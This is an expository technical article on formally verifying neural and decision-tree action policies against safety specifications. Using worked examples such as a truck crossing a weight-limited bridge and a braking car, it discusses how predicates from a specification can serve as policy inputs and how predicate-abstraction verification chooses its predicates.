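# Using a safety specification's predicates as a learned policy's inputs

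## Policies, specifications and predicates

In planning and reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that picks an action for each state of the system it controls. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but they increasingly train one, usually a neural network, from examples or a reward signal. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that such a policy will not bring the system into a forbidden state in any possible run. Besides the policy, the proof needs a model of how the system moves and a specification, which formally states what the policy must do. Both contain many predicates, which are conditions on the state that are either true or false, such as x ≤ 5 or x = y + 1.

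A learned policy normally takes raw numbers as input, such as positions, speeds and counts. It can also take the truth values of predicates already in the model and the specification, so that its inputs use the same terms as the later proof. This may allow a smaller policy and an easier proof, but a policy with less information about the state could be less capable, or the finished proof could cover less.

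### A truck and a bridge

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, a 2022 technical report by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, contains a good small example. A truck has to carry fifteen packages to the far end of a straight road with ten locations. The bridge between locations 9 and 10 can hold the truck with at most one package.

State variables are the quantities that together describe the situation. Here they are the truck's position, its load, and the number of packages at each of the ten locations, all whole numbers. A state is one complete set of these twelve values. The truck has four actions: drive forward, drive backward, pick up and drop. Each action has a guard, the condition under which it is applicable. Dropping a package requires load ≥ 1, and picking one up at location 4 requires position = 4 and at least one package there. Studies differ in how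 they handle actions whose guards are false. In the truck study, the run stops if the policy picks one, whereas Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, filter them out first and let the policy choose among the rest.

The specification consists of a start condition, a goal condition and a failure condition. At the start, the truck and all the packages are on the near side of the bridge, and some packages may already be aboard. The goal is fifteen packages at location 10. Failure is an overloaded truck on the bridge. As a condition on the state variables, position = 10 and load ≥ 2 will do, since that is the state in which an overloaded truck comes off the bridge. (It also condemns a truck that picks up two packages on the far side. Formal conditions often catch a little more than their author had in mind.)

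Putrich and colleagues call a policy unsafe if some run from a start state reaches a failure state before it reaches a goal state. By this definition, a truck that delivers all fifteen packages and then loads two of them for the drive home is safe, because it reached the goal before the failure. A truck that shuttles between locations 3 and 4 forever and delivers nothing is also safe, because it never reaches a failure state.

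### What a verifier decides

A verifier is a program that takes the model, the policy and the specification and checks whether any run from any start state can reach failure before the goal. It either proves that none can or produces a run that does. When actions have uncertain outcomes (some of the trucks that Putrich and colleagues study can slip on ice), the proof has to cover every outcome with a probability above zero.

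Testing from sampled start states can prove that a policy is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The start condition of the truck example admits more than 11.7 million states: nine positions for the truck, times 1,307,504 ways to spread fifteen packages over nine locations and the truck itself. Putrich and colleagues evaluate their policies by simulation from 50,000 sampled start states, which would cover fewer than one in two hundred of the truck example's start states. A single failed run shows that the policy is unsafe, but if every run succeeds, a bad run may still begin in a state that nobody sampled. For this reason, the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the deliberate search for bad runs. Falsification can handle larger systems and needs fewer assumptions, but failing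 to find a bad run does not prove that none exists.

It is also not enough to check that no action leads directly to failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle. The car has not hit anything yet, but it may already be going too fast for braking to prevent a crash. In that case, the decision that made the crash unavoidable came several steps before it, so the verifier has to follow the policy and its environment together, step by step.

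### Why the proof is expensive

The obvious problem is the number of states. The truck example has about 33 million, counting only those in which the packages add up to fifteen. Doubling the road to twenty locations and the cargo to thirty packages raises the count above 900 trillion. Vinzent and colleagues tried plain enumeration, with a program that ran the policy from every start state and recorded every state it could reach. The program finished a small racetrack task in under a second but ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every other task, including the truck. More memory would probably be enough for the truck, but not for the largest benchmark that Putrich and colleagues use, which has at least 10⁴⁵ states.

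A second difficulty is analyzing the network that makes each decision. Each hidden neuron in the truck's layered policy network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Running the network on one state is trivial, but determining whether it picks "drive forward" in at least one of millions of states is much harder, because each hidden neuron splits the problem into two cases. The smallest truck network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, which makes 2³² on-off patterns, more than four billion. The largest has 64 neurons per layer and 2¹²⁸ patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns in bulk, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the computation required by the known exact methods grows exponentially with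 the size of the network.

The usual tool for such questions is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. For the truck, the solver searches for whole numbers such that position = 9, load ≥ 2, every neuron's output follows from its inputs, and the network's score for "drive forward" is the highest. If it finds such numbers, they describe a state in which the policy drives an overloaded truck onto the bridge. If it proves that none exist, the policy never does so.

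Vinzent and colleagues gave a solver a query much like this one, as a baseline for their own method. With 16 neurons per layer, the solver took 57 seconds to find a failure that occurs after one step. Such a failure can only be a truck that starts beside the bridge with two or more packages aboard and drives on. With 32 neurons per layer, the solver took 20,548 seconds, nearly six hours, and with 64 it found nothing within the twelve-hour limit. Their own method ran far faster with Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, than with a general solver. However, Marabou works with real numbers, so it may return a solution in which the truck carries one and a half packages. The search must then continue separately with load ≤ 1 and with load ≥ 2.

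The two problems make each other worse when the query is about a whole run. The formula then needs a copy of the network for every step, rather than the single copy needed for one decision. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann call the resulting blow-up prohibitive in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

Some policies are decision trees instead of networks. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of each branch. For example, when load ≥ 2, the action might be to drop if position = 9 and to drive forward otherwise. Each branch is already a list of conditions in the solver's language, with no hidden layers to analyze. However, a tree may need a great many branches to match a network's behavior.

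### Three places for a predicate

Some learned models accept only true-or-false inputs, so their designers have to translate the state first. The standard translation is one-hot encoding, which has one input for every value that each state variable can take. The truck's position gives ten inputs (position = 1, position = 2 and so on). The load and the ten package counts, each between 0 and 15, give sixteen apiece, for a total of 186. The encoding loses no information, but it is clumsy because load ≥ 2 becomes "load = 2 or load = 3 or ...", with fourteen alternatives. The other option is to use specification features, which are the predicates that occur in the guards, the goal condition and the failure condition. With these features, load ≥ 2 is a single input because it occurs in the failure condition.

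The same predicate, load ≥ 2, can be used in three ways, and a result about one use may not hold for the others.

A predicate's truth value can be an extra input beside the raw variables. The truck's network then reads the load, say 7, and a bit that is true because the load is at least 2. Every policy that was possible before remains possible. The bit adds no information, but the network no longer has to learn where the threshold lies. Some other inputs derived from a specification do add information. Manganaris and colleagues describe a line of reinforcement learning, begun in 2014, in which the policy reads the ordinary state together with the state of an automaton, an abstract machine that tracks progress through the specified task. If the truck had to visit location 1 before crossing the bridge, the automaton would record that visit, which none of the twelve raw variables does.

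Predicates can replace the raw variables as a policy's inputs. Putrich and colleagues train policies whose only input is either a one-hot encoding or specification features. This replacement can lose information. If load ≥ 1 and load ≥ 2 are the only inputs that concern the load, the policy can't distinguish a truck with two packages from one with nine, other things being equal, and must treat them alike. But coarser inputs can also make a policy easier to verify. Kresse and colleagues study controllers that divide a continuous state space into finitely many cells and take one action throughout each cell, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They also cite earlier findings that coarse inputs often reduce performance only slightly on standard control tasks. However, their cells are axis-aligned boxes that aren't derived from a specification.

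Alternatively, only the verifier can use the predicates. In Vinzent and colleagues' method, the network still takes raw numbers as input, and the verifier uses the predicates to group states into abstract states, which it explores instead of the individual ones. If the groups are too coarse, later versions of the method add predicates and check again. A poor choice of predicates can waste days of computing or leave the safety question unanswered, but it cannot change how the truck drives.

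### Policy verification in 2026

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers only 18 papers on testing or verifying neural policies, selected from the literature from 2018 to early 2023. Most work on network verification at the time dealt with single calls to a network, as in image classification.

The field has grown since, but its emphasis is still on single calls. In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues divide the methods into those that check one decision at a time and those that reason about whole runs, and they find the first group far more mature. Only three of the methods in their comparison table cover more than a single step, and two of those offer probabilistic guarantees instead of a proof. There are no standard benchmarks for whole runs, and the survey identifies scale as the main bottleneck.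 The annual contest for verification tools also emphasises single calls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and each contest problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Until this year's new version, the contest's specification language could not express a property that involves two applications of the same network. The organisers still describe network verification as an open problem.

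Manganaris and colleagues write that methods based on a discrete model of the world can check the richest specifications and give strong guarantees, but that the number of abstract states explodes and a faithful discrete model is unrealistic for most robots. Researchers have moved towards numerical methods, which scale better but handle fewer kinds of property. Many verifiers also accept only fairly small networks of a simple type, while the leading robot policies are now transformers and diffusion models. Results from planning problems with exact models, such as the truck problem, are therefore weak evidence about a household robot. Kresse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still chose discrete inputs because they make proofs about whole runs more tractable.

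If a truck policy with specification features as inputs is smaller than one with 186 one-hot inputs, and the verifier finishes with it sooner, the gain could come from the specification or just from a richer or coarser input. There may simply be fewer features, or one bit may express what one-hot encoding represents with a separate input for each value. A list of predicates of the same length from another source, or a plain grid, might work as well. A comparison with such a list is needed to identify the source of the gain.

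The choice of inputs may also remove behaviour or properties that someone would want to check. Suppose the truck's owner later allows loads of up to five packages on the open road. A policy whose inputs distinguish only none, one and "two or more" can respect that limit by never taking a third package, but it can't reliably load five and then stop.

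## What a set of predicates lets a policy express

Small examples show exactly how much a predicate can help or hurt a policy. The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named, and readers can check them by hand.

### One test or nineteen leaves

For example, a policy might have to act when x ≥ y and wait otherwise, where x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The hundred possible states form a square grid, with x running across and y running up. The policy must act in the 55 states on or below the diagonal x = y.

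Suppose the policy is a decision tree in which each test involves only one variable, such as x ≤ 4. The tests along a branch restrict x and y separately, so the states that reach a given leaf (the end of a branch) form a box, meaning every combination of some set of x values with some set of y values. The policy must act in both (3, 3) and (7, 7), but a leaf containing both would also contain (3, 7), where the policy must wait. The same problem arises for any two states on the diagonal, so the ten diagonal states need ten separate leaves. The nine states just above the diagonal, from (1, 2) to (9, 10), need nine separate "wait" leaves, because a leaf containing both (3, 4) and (7, 8), for example, would also contain (7, 4), where the policy must act. The tree therefore has at least 19 leaves, or at least 2n − 1 when the values run from 1 to n.

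Nineteen leaves are also enough. The tree alternates between testing y and x: if y ≤ 1, act; otherwise, if x ≤ 1, wait; otherwise, if y ≤ 2, act; and so on, until only (10, 10) remains. A tree that can test x ≥ y directly needs only two leaves.

One-hot inputs do worse when the policy is a plain list of conjunctions, such as "x = 7 and y = 4", and acts if any entry on the list is true. Without negation, an entry can cover a single state, a whole column or a whole row. Only the column x = 10 and the row y = 1 lie entirely inside the region where the policy must act. Those two entries cover 19 of the 55 states, and each of the other 36 needs its own entry, so the list needs 38 entries. Negated inputs shorten the list to ten entries, one per column, but the entries get long ("x = 4 and y is not 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10").

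| Form of the policy | Values 1 to 10 | Values 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one variable per test | 19 leaves | 199 leaves |
| List of conjunctions of one-hot inputs, no negation | 38 entries | 4,853 entries |
| Tree that can test x ≥ y | 2 leaves | 2 leaves |

This comparison favors the predicate x ≥ y as much as any could, because the rule to learn is the predicate itself. If the rule were "act if x ≥ 4", the ordinary tree would have two leaves and the input x ≥ y would be useless.

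The comparison x ≥ y can also come from a generic list of features instead of a specification. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees*, Krishna, Puhrsch and Wies (2015) train trees to separate the states that a program can reach from those that lead to an error. They normally give the learner the program's variables and every sum and difference of two variables, and the learner picks the thresholds. In their introductory example the tree has to express x + y ≠ 0, which takes three leaves with the sum as a feature. Since x ≥ y is the same as x − y ≥ 0, the two-leaf tree needs only the difference x − y, which is on their list. For the truck's twelve variables the list would have 144 entries (the variables themselves, 66 sums and 66 differences), fewer than the 186 one-hot inputs.

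The generic list was enough for most of their tests. Their tool verified all 22 benchmarks, but they picked these from problems that were hard for at least one rival tool, so the result isn't a measure of average performance. Two benchmarks needed more than sums and differences, so Krishna and colleagues built further combinations from constants in the program's text. Four needed remainders, such as x mod 2. Training may also miss a small tree that exists. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so practical learners choose one test at a time and don't revise earlier choices.

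### States that a policy cannot tell apart

Let P be a set of predicates, and let α(s) be the list of their truth values in state s. A policy with these predicates as its only inputs has the form

π(s) = π′(α(s)).

The function α turns the state into a row of true-or-false values, one per predicate, and π′, the learned part, uses that row to choose an action. With |P| predicates there are at most 2^|P| possible rows, so π′ has to choose actions for at most that many inputs, however many states there are. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, use the same two-stage form for reinforcement learning on merged states.

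Often, far fewer than 2ⁿ combinations of n predicates can occur. Load ≥ 1 and load ≥ 2 have three possible combinations, not four, because the second implies the first. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997), which introduced predicate abstraction, analysed a Philips protocol for sending data over an unreliable channel. The protocol had infinitely many states because packets could have any length. Graf and Saidi used 19 predicates from the protocol's guards, which allow 524,288 combinations, and found only 475 abstract states, even though they counted the same combination at different control positions as different states.

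States with the same row of truth values are indistinguishable to the policy, which must take the same action in all of them. Conversely, any policy that takes one action throughout each such group fits the form above. A safe policy therefore exists in a given vocabulary exactly when some safe policy acts uniformly within each group, at least among the states it can reach. It isn't enough for every state to have a safe action. If steering left is the only safe action in one state and steering right is the only safe action in another, and the car can't avoid arriving at one or the other, a policy that can't distinguish them will sometimes crash. (A controller with a memory might tell them apart by what came before. A policy in the sense used here goes by the current state alone.)

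Abel and colleagues give a limit on the reward lost by merging states. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. If merged states agree to within ε on the long-run value of every action, the best policy for the merged problem loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². When ε = 0, nothing is lost. With γ = 0.95, the highest possible long-run value is 20, and an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 8. At ε = 0.025 the limit reaches 20, so it no longer rules out any possible loss.

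Even a tight limit of this kind would not prove that a policy is safe. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every step before a crash and nothing afterwards. With the same discount factor, a crash after 100 steps lowers the value to about 0.6 percent below its maximum, so two states can have almost equal values even though one leads to a crash and the other doesn't.

A vocabulary may also be rich enough to express a good policy and still result in a worse one after training. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) compares five criteria for merging states. The loosest merges states that share the same best action. The best policy then takes the same action throughout each group, so π′ can express it. But states with the same best action may have very different values, so standard planning on the merged states, or Q-learning, which estimates the value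 of each action, can produce a worse policy. According to the paper, methods that search through policies directly may still work. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that the predicates were too few.

In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues keep every integer variable of the program among the inputs to their decision trees, so the trees lose no expressive power. They can separate any finite sample of positive and negative states, if necessary by giving each state its own leaf.

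### The predicate that a braking car needs

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. The policy has two actions, hold speed and brake fully, and its only input is the failure condition, whether the car has hit the obstacle.

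Until the car collides, the collision predicate has the same value at 100 metres from the obstacle as at 10, so a policy with only that input must do the same thing at both distances. If it holds speed, the car crashes. If it brakes, a car that starts 100 metres away stops 60 metres short of the obstacle and stays there, which is safe but useless. Adding the goal condition as an input, say a stop within five metres of the obstacle, changes little, because that condition is also false at both distances.

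The policy needs the predicate d ≥ v²/2a, which compares the distance d with the stopping distance. This predicate comes from the proof that the car is safe, where it serves as an inductive invariant, and does not occur in the failure condition or the goal condition. Krishna and colleagues define an inductive invariant as a condition that holds in every start state, still holds after any step the system can take from a state where it holds, and never holds in a failure state. Checking these three requirements is enough to prove safety for runs of any length, without following the runs themselves.

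The braking predicate passes the test if the car brakes. The margin is d − v²/2a, the distance left minus the stopping distance. If a car has 40 metres left and is travelling at 20 metres per second, one second of full braking takes it 17.5 metres forward and slows it to 15 metres per second. It then has 22.5 metres left and a stopping distance of 225/10 = 22.5 metres, so the margin is still zero. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so a margin that starts at zero or more stays there until the car has stopped. Holding speed at 20 metres per second reduces the margin by 20 metres every second.

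"The car has not collided", the negation of the failure condition, does not pass. It is true at 10 metres and 20 metres per second, but a second later it is false, however hard the car brakes. *Understanding IC3* (Bradley, 2012), an account of a leading verification algorithm, calls such a state a counterexample to induction and gives a small example. A program starts with x = 1 and y = 1, and in each round it adds the old x to y and 1 to x. The property y ≥ 1 is always true, but it isn't inductive: from x = −1 and y = 1, the next value of y would be 0. The program never reaches that state, but y ≥ 1 alone doesn't exclude it. Adding x ≥ 0 completes the proof, even though y ≥ 1 does not mention x.

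The same gap exists in a real specification. In *European Train Control System*, Platzer and Quesel (2009) built a formal model from the informal description of that signalling standard. A train has permission to run up to a certain point, beyond which it must not exceed a given speed. The model included a test for when to start braking but did not specify the distance, and it did not always prevent collisions. They then proved that a fully braking train obeys its limits exactly when v² − w² ≤ 2b × (distance left), where v is the train's current speed, w the permitted speed beyond the point, and b the braking power. A train slowing from 50 to 30 metres per second with b = 0.5 needs 1,600 metres. With w = 0, the formula is the same as the car's predicate. Someone who had collected input features from the informal standard would have missed this condition.

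### From the failure condition to the invariant

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, gives a systematic way to get from a desired result to a condition on the present state. The weakest precondition of a program step and a desired result is the condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the step to finish with that result. For a simple assignment, it can be found by substitution. Dijkstra's example is a program that must set m to the larger of x and y, which means that m equals x or y, m ≥ x and m ≥ y. For the step "set m to x", replacing m by x makes the first two parts trivially true and turns the third into x ≥ y, which Dijkstra uses as the step's guard. In such a model the predicate that shrinks a tree from 19 leaves to two would be among the specification features.

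The method works well on the truck, whose failure condition is position = 10 and load ≥ 2. Driving forward adds 1 to the position, so it leads to failure from position = 9 with load ≥ 2. Picking up a package adds 1 to the load, so it leads to failure from position = 10 with load ≥ 1. These predicates all occur in the failure condition or in a guard (position = 9 is part of the guard for picking up a package there). A policy that never drives forward in the first case and never picks up in the second is safe, and for that policy the plain negation of the failure condition is an inductive invariant. Such a policy can also deliver every package. To do so, it needs the truck's position, whether the load is zero, one or more, and which locations still have packages, and the specification features contain all of this.

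The car needs several rounds of the calculation because it has momentum. A car braking fully from 20 metres per second needs at least 17.5 metres to avoid a collision in the first second. A second round gives 30 metres, a third 37.5 and a fourth 40. The car has then stopped, so further rounds add nothing, and the result equals v²/2a. A faster car needs more rounds, so finding the general formula takes some insight or, as in the train study, solving the equations of motion. Dijkstra makes a similar point about programs with loops, whose invariants seem to require "invention". Bradley notes that for systems with finitely many states, a complete backward search from the error states finds the weakest condition that makes a property inductive. But the search ignores where runs begin, so it may explore states that no run would reach.

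A failed proof can also reveal the missing predicate. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel et al., 2016), a tutorial for a theorem prover, uses the example of a car that must not pass a stop sign. The first model lets the car accelerate at any time. The attempt to prove it safe fails and leaves an unproved formula, which amounts to the braking predicate rearranged to require that the car's braking power be at least v² divided by twice the remaining distance.

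A policy that decides once a second needs a stricter predicate than d ≥ v²/2a. Suppose it holds speed whenever d ≥ v²/2a is true. At 50 metres the predicate is true, so the car drives on, and one second later it has 30 metres left and needs 40 to stop. The proof uses d ≥ v²/2a as its invariant, but the policy should read whether that invariant will still hold after another second at the same speed. This condition is the weakest precondition of "hold speed" and works out as d ≥ v²/2a + v, or 60 metres. Quesel and colleagues derive the general version for a car that may accelerate between decisions. If this car could speed up by 2 metres per second every second, it would need 69.4 metres.

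A specification can also contain too few predicates for the verifier. Graf and Saidi call it essential to use the guards, because each abstract state then determines which steps are possible. Their first example is a protocol that resends each message until the receiver acknowledges it. They wanted to prove that the list of received messages always equals the list of sent ones, or lacks only the latest. Two predicates from the guards gave a graph of five abstract states, which wasn't enough to prove the property. Adding the property's own two predicates didn't make the graph more precise. The proof succeeded when they added a predicate about the system's internal state, that the message in the channel is the last one sent. They compare supplying a new predicate to supplying an auxiliary invariant, but consider it easier because the user doesn't have to work out when the predicate holds.

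This matters a good deal for working out where a gain comes from. A policy that takes d ≥ v²/2a + v as an input may well be tiny and easy to verify, but the person who wrote that predicate had already done much of the safety proof.

### What a finished proof still covers

If ordinary code computes the predicates exactly, predicate inputs don't limit which properties a verifier can check, because the policy π′(α(s)) is still a function of the raw state. For example, a truck policy might read only load ≥ 1 and load ≥ 2. These inputs limit how the truck can behave, but a verifier can still determine whether it ever carries exactly seven packages by replacing each input with its definition and working with the raw variables. Because the verifier has to handle those variables, part of the hoped-for reduction in verification work may be lost.

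The list does get shorter when the verifier itself works only with the predicates. The abstract state "load ≥ 2" doesn't specify the exact load, so the verifier can't express a property about seven packages. Also, in Graf and Saidi's construction, every real run has a counterpart among the abstract runs, but some abstract runs have no real counterpart. A property of all runs, such as "the truck never fails", therefore carries over from the abstract model to the real system. The existence of a particular kind of run may not carry over. The abstract model can contain a path on which the truck delivers everything even if the real truck has no such path, and an abstract path to failure may likewise be a false alarm. Adding predicates can remove both problems, but it also increases the number of abstract states.

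When a learned model estimates the predicates, for instance from a camera image, the proof shows only that the car is safe as long as the estimates are right. If the model estimates that there is enough room to stop when there isn't, the car can crash even though the policy does what the proof allows. Exact code also depends on correct readings of distance and speed, but the problem is milder because an engineer can often state a sensor's error as a range and include that range in the proof. Few learned image models come with such a range.

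Specifications also change after training. Suppose the braking car must now handle icy roads, where it slows by only 2 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second it then needs 100 metres to stop, or 120 with a one-second delay. The old policy's only input is whether the distance is at least 60 metres. That input is true at both 70 and 300 metres, on ice and on dry road, so the policy must do the same in all four cases. If it holds speed, the car will crash on ice, but if it brakes everywhere, the car will never arrive. A verifier that works on the raw state will find the crash, but retraining with the old input cannot produce a policy that is both safe and useful. The engineers have to add an input for ice, or raise the threshold to 120 metres on every road and accept slower driving in good weather. In the stop-sign tutorial, delayed decisions, brakes of uncertain strength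 and a disturbance from the road each similarly change the formula for when the car may accelerate.

Walsh and colleagues met a related problem when they transferred merged states from one task to another. In their small grid world, each state consists of two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. The criterion that preserves only the best action kept just the horizontal position, and planning with that variable alone gave poor policies in new versions of the task. A stricter criterion, which also preserves the value of the best action, kept both coordinates and lost nothing. Their procedure keeps every variable that matters in at least one of several sample tasks. The equivalent for specification features would be to collect predicates from several versions of the specification that the owner might plausibly adopt, including the preconditions that each version's safety proof needs.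 This adds inputs from the start, and it helps only if the later specification resembles one the owner thought of.

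## Policy predicate abstraction and its choice of predicates

Verification also requires a choice of predicates, whatever the policy's inputs. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues introduced policy predicate abstraction, which differs from Graf and Saidi's predicate abstraction by following only the actions the policy would take. The policies take raw numbers as input, while the verifier represents the state with predicates, and this mismatch accounts for part of the computation the method requires.

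### Abstract states and the transition query

The verifier works with a set P of predicates, each a linear constraint on the state variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. An abstract state is one row of truth values for P and stands for all the concrete states with that row. The verifier links an abstract state A to an abstract state A′ if it can find a concrete state s that meets four conditions:

- s lies in A
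- the action's guard holds in s
- the action can lead from s to a state in A′
- the policy picks that action in s.

Ordinary predicate abstraction uses only the first three.

Vinzent and colleagues give a small example with two variables, x and y, both between 0 and 5, and one predicate, x ≥ y. An action requires x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. An SMT solver checks whether the action can turn the predicate from true to false by looking for values with x ≥ y and x − 1 < y, such as x = y = 1. If the policy is a network with outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃, where n₂ is this action's score, the query also includes the network's arithmetic and the conditions n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. The action can make the predicate false only from states with x = y, so if the network scores another action higher in all of those states, the abstraction under the policy has no transition from true to false for this action.

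Each step of the policy meets the four conditions, so every real run has an abstract counterpart, as in Graf and Saidi's construction. The policy is therefore safe if the verifier has explored every group it can reach from the start and none contains a failure state. An abstract path to failure that matches no real run is a false alarm, called a spurious counterexample. It can arise when one concrete state justifies the link into a group and a different state justifies the link out, so that no single run can follow both.

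Each query concerns one decision and needs one copy of the network, but there can be a great many queries because any of the 2^|P| rows might be a successor. The program therefore runs easier checks first. It uses small queries to find which predicates' values the action determines, then tries values for the rest. For each candidate, it checks whether the model allows the step, ignoring the network. It then runs the network query with real numbers instead of whole numbers, and looks for a whole-number solution only if this query has a solution. A version without these shortcuts built the abstraction in only a few of the experiments.

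### Too few predicates and too many

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues still chose the predicates themselves. They used thresholds of the form v ≥ c on single variables and added them step by step, halving the remaining intervals, until the predicates separated all values and every group held a single state. Besides the truck, they tested a racing car that must not hit a wall (Racetrack), six or eight blocks that must be rearranged without putting too many on the table (Blocksworld), and the 8-puzzle, with one tile barred from one position.

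Runtime was typically lowest with an intermediate number of predicates. With few predicates, each group covers a large region of the network's inputs, so each solver query takes a long time. Adding predicates makes the queries easier but increases the number of groups exponentially. On the two Blocksworld tasks, runtime was lowest with 40 and 56 percent of the largest set. In both cases, the predicates included every threshold except those on move costs, which the failure condition doesn't mention. Each block has its own move-cost counter, which goes up by one each time the policy tries to move that block and fails.

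How much the method proved varied a good deal:

- **Racetrack:** it proved nothing until the set was complete, when the abstraction no longer abstracted anything.
- **Blocksworld:** it proved the policies safe from every start state once all the predicates except those on move costs were in.
- **8-puzzle:** it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, many of them with smaller sets.

The other 61 may not all be false alarms, since a separate search in the same study found a real two-step failure for one of the 8-puzzle networks.

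Momentum plausibly explains the Racetrack result. Like the braking car, a racing car is in danger when its speed is too high for the distance it has left, and thresholds on one variable at a time express that comparison badly. In Blocksworld, the danger depends on the number of blocks on the table, which is already a variable in the model.

In the experiments with larger predicate sets, verifying a policy could take less time than verifying the whole model with no policy, because a fixed policy visits few of the groups. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this result depends on their networks being small.

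### Letting failed proofs choose the predicates

Knowing that there is a minimum in the middle helps little without knowing where it lies. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice of predicates with a refinement loop. The verifier starts with no predicates and looks for an abstract path to failure. If there is none, the policy is safe. If there is one, the verifier tries to match it with a real run. A match shows that the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the path is spurious, and the verifier adds predicates and searches again.

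The truck illustrates this (the example is worked out by hand, not taken from the study). With no predicates, all states form a single group. This group contains both start states and failure states, so the first abstract path to failure has no steps. No start state is a failure state, so this path is spurious, and the verifier adds the two parts of the failure condition, position = 10 and load ≥ 2, as predicates.

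Suppose the policy never drives onto the bridge with two or more packages, but would sometimes pick up a package on the far side. The next abstract path might then be to cross with one package and pick up a second at location 10. All the packages start on the near side, so no real run can begin this way, whatever the policy does. The model's transitions therefore make the path spurious. To remove it, the verifier takes the guard that cannot hold and adds its parts as predicates, along with their weakest preconditions for the earlier steps. In this example, the new predicates are "at least one package at location 10" and position = 9. The abstract states now record that location 10 is empty at the start, which rules out the path.

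A different policy can produce a path that is spurious because of the network's own decisions. Suppose the abstract path is one step, driving onto the bridge with load ≥ 2. The model allows this, so the verifier picks one real run, say from location 9 with two packages, and evaluates the network there. The network drops a package instead. The abstract step exists only because the same group contains another state, with seven packages, in which the network does drive on. The verifier then separates the two states by adding a predicate, such as load < 7, for each variable on which they differ. It also adds the weakest preconditions of these predicates for any earlier steps.

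In this example, the truck with seven packages could also be a start state. The failure would then be real, and the loop would have tried the wrong start state first. Something similar probably happened in the experiments. For the truck network with 32 neurons per layer, 20 of the 22 rounds dealt with the network's decisions, and Vinzent and colleagues presume that the loop was searching for the right start state.

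They also tried separating the offending state from all others instead of from one particular state. This was faster on 11 mostly easy problems, but splitting between two states solved three more. Either way, the loop checks only one real run per round, which avoids a query with several copies of the network. A round may therefore miss a real failure, but every refinement splits at least one group and the number of states is finite, so the loop always ends with a proof or a real failure, given enough time.

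The difficulty is running time. Over 27 combinations of task and network, with a twelve-hour limit for each, the loop proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. It usually struggled beyond about 80 predicates, although two 8-puzzle proofs succeeded with 123 and 128, each taking more than eleven hours. The loop solved seven more problems when it first explored the groups whose truth values most resemble the failure condition than when it searched without such guidance.

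For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues encoded the same networks in the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. None proved any policy safe, and IC3, the algorithm that Bradley explains, didn't finish on any problem. nuXmv did better at finding failures, and its methods together found all six. On three of these, its fastest method was much faster than the loop, for example taking 16.5 seconds against 281 on the 8-puzzle. The loop was faster on the three truck failures, taking 1.3, 64 and 1.4 seconds against 246, 1,500 and 16. All six failures occur within four steps, which suits a search that unrolls the run step by step. nuXmv isn't built for neural networks, so the comparison supports using a specialised tool over a general one but doesn't show how the loop compares with other specialised tools.

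### Policies that read the move costs

Only some of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle networks take the cost counters as inputs. A policy whose inputs indicate which blocks are expensive to move is the more natural design, but in the 2022 experiments Vinzent and colleagues found that verifying such policies was sometimes infeasible. In those cases they reported results for the cost-ignoring policies instead.

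The 2023 loop could verify more of them, so a comparison is possible. Single runs are unreliable because the loop's results depend on which states the solver happens to return. In the 2023 workshop paper *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues therefore ran the loop ten times per problem with different random seeds. The table gives both sets of results in seconds. The averages count a run that hit the twelve-hour limit as 24 hours.

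| Blocks | Neurons per layer | Ignores costs: one run | Ignores costs: average of ten | Reads costs: one run | Reads costs: average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 370 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 13 | 19 | 604 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 64 | 82 | 160 | 25,082 | 69,000 |
| 6 | 16 | 255 | 92 | 2,413 | 950 |
| 6 | 32 | 281 | 150 | 1,324 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,934 | 13,000 | unfinished | unfinished |

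The gap ranges from a factor of 3 to more than 400, but it has the same direction in all six rows. All the policies that the loop finished were safe. The two kinds of policy are separately trained networks, so chance in training may explain some of the difference, but it is very unlikely to explain it in all six rows.

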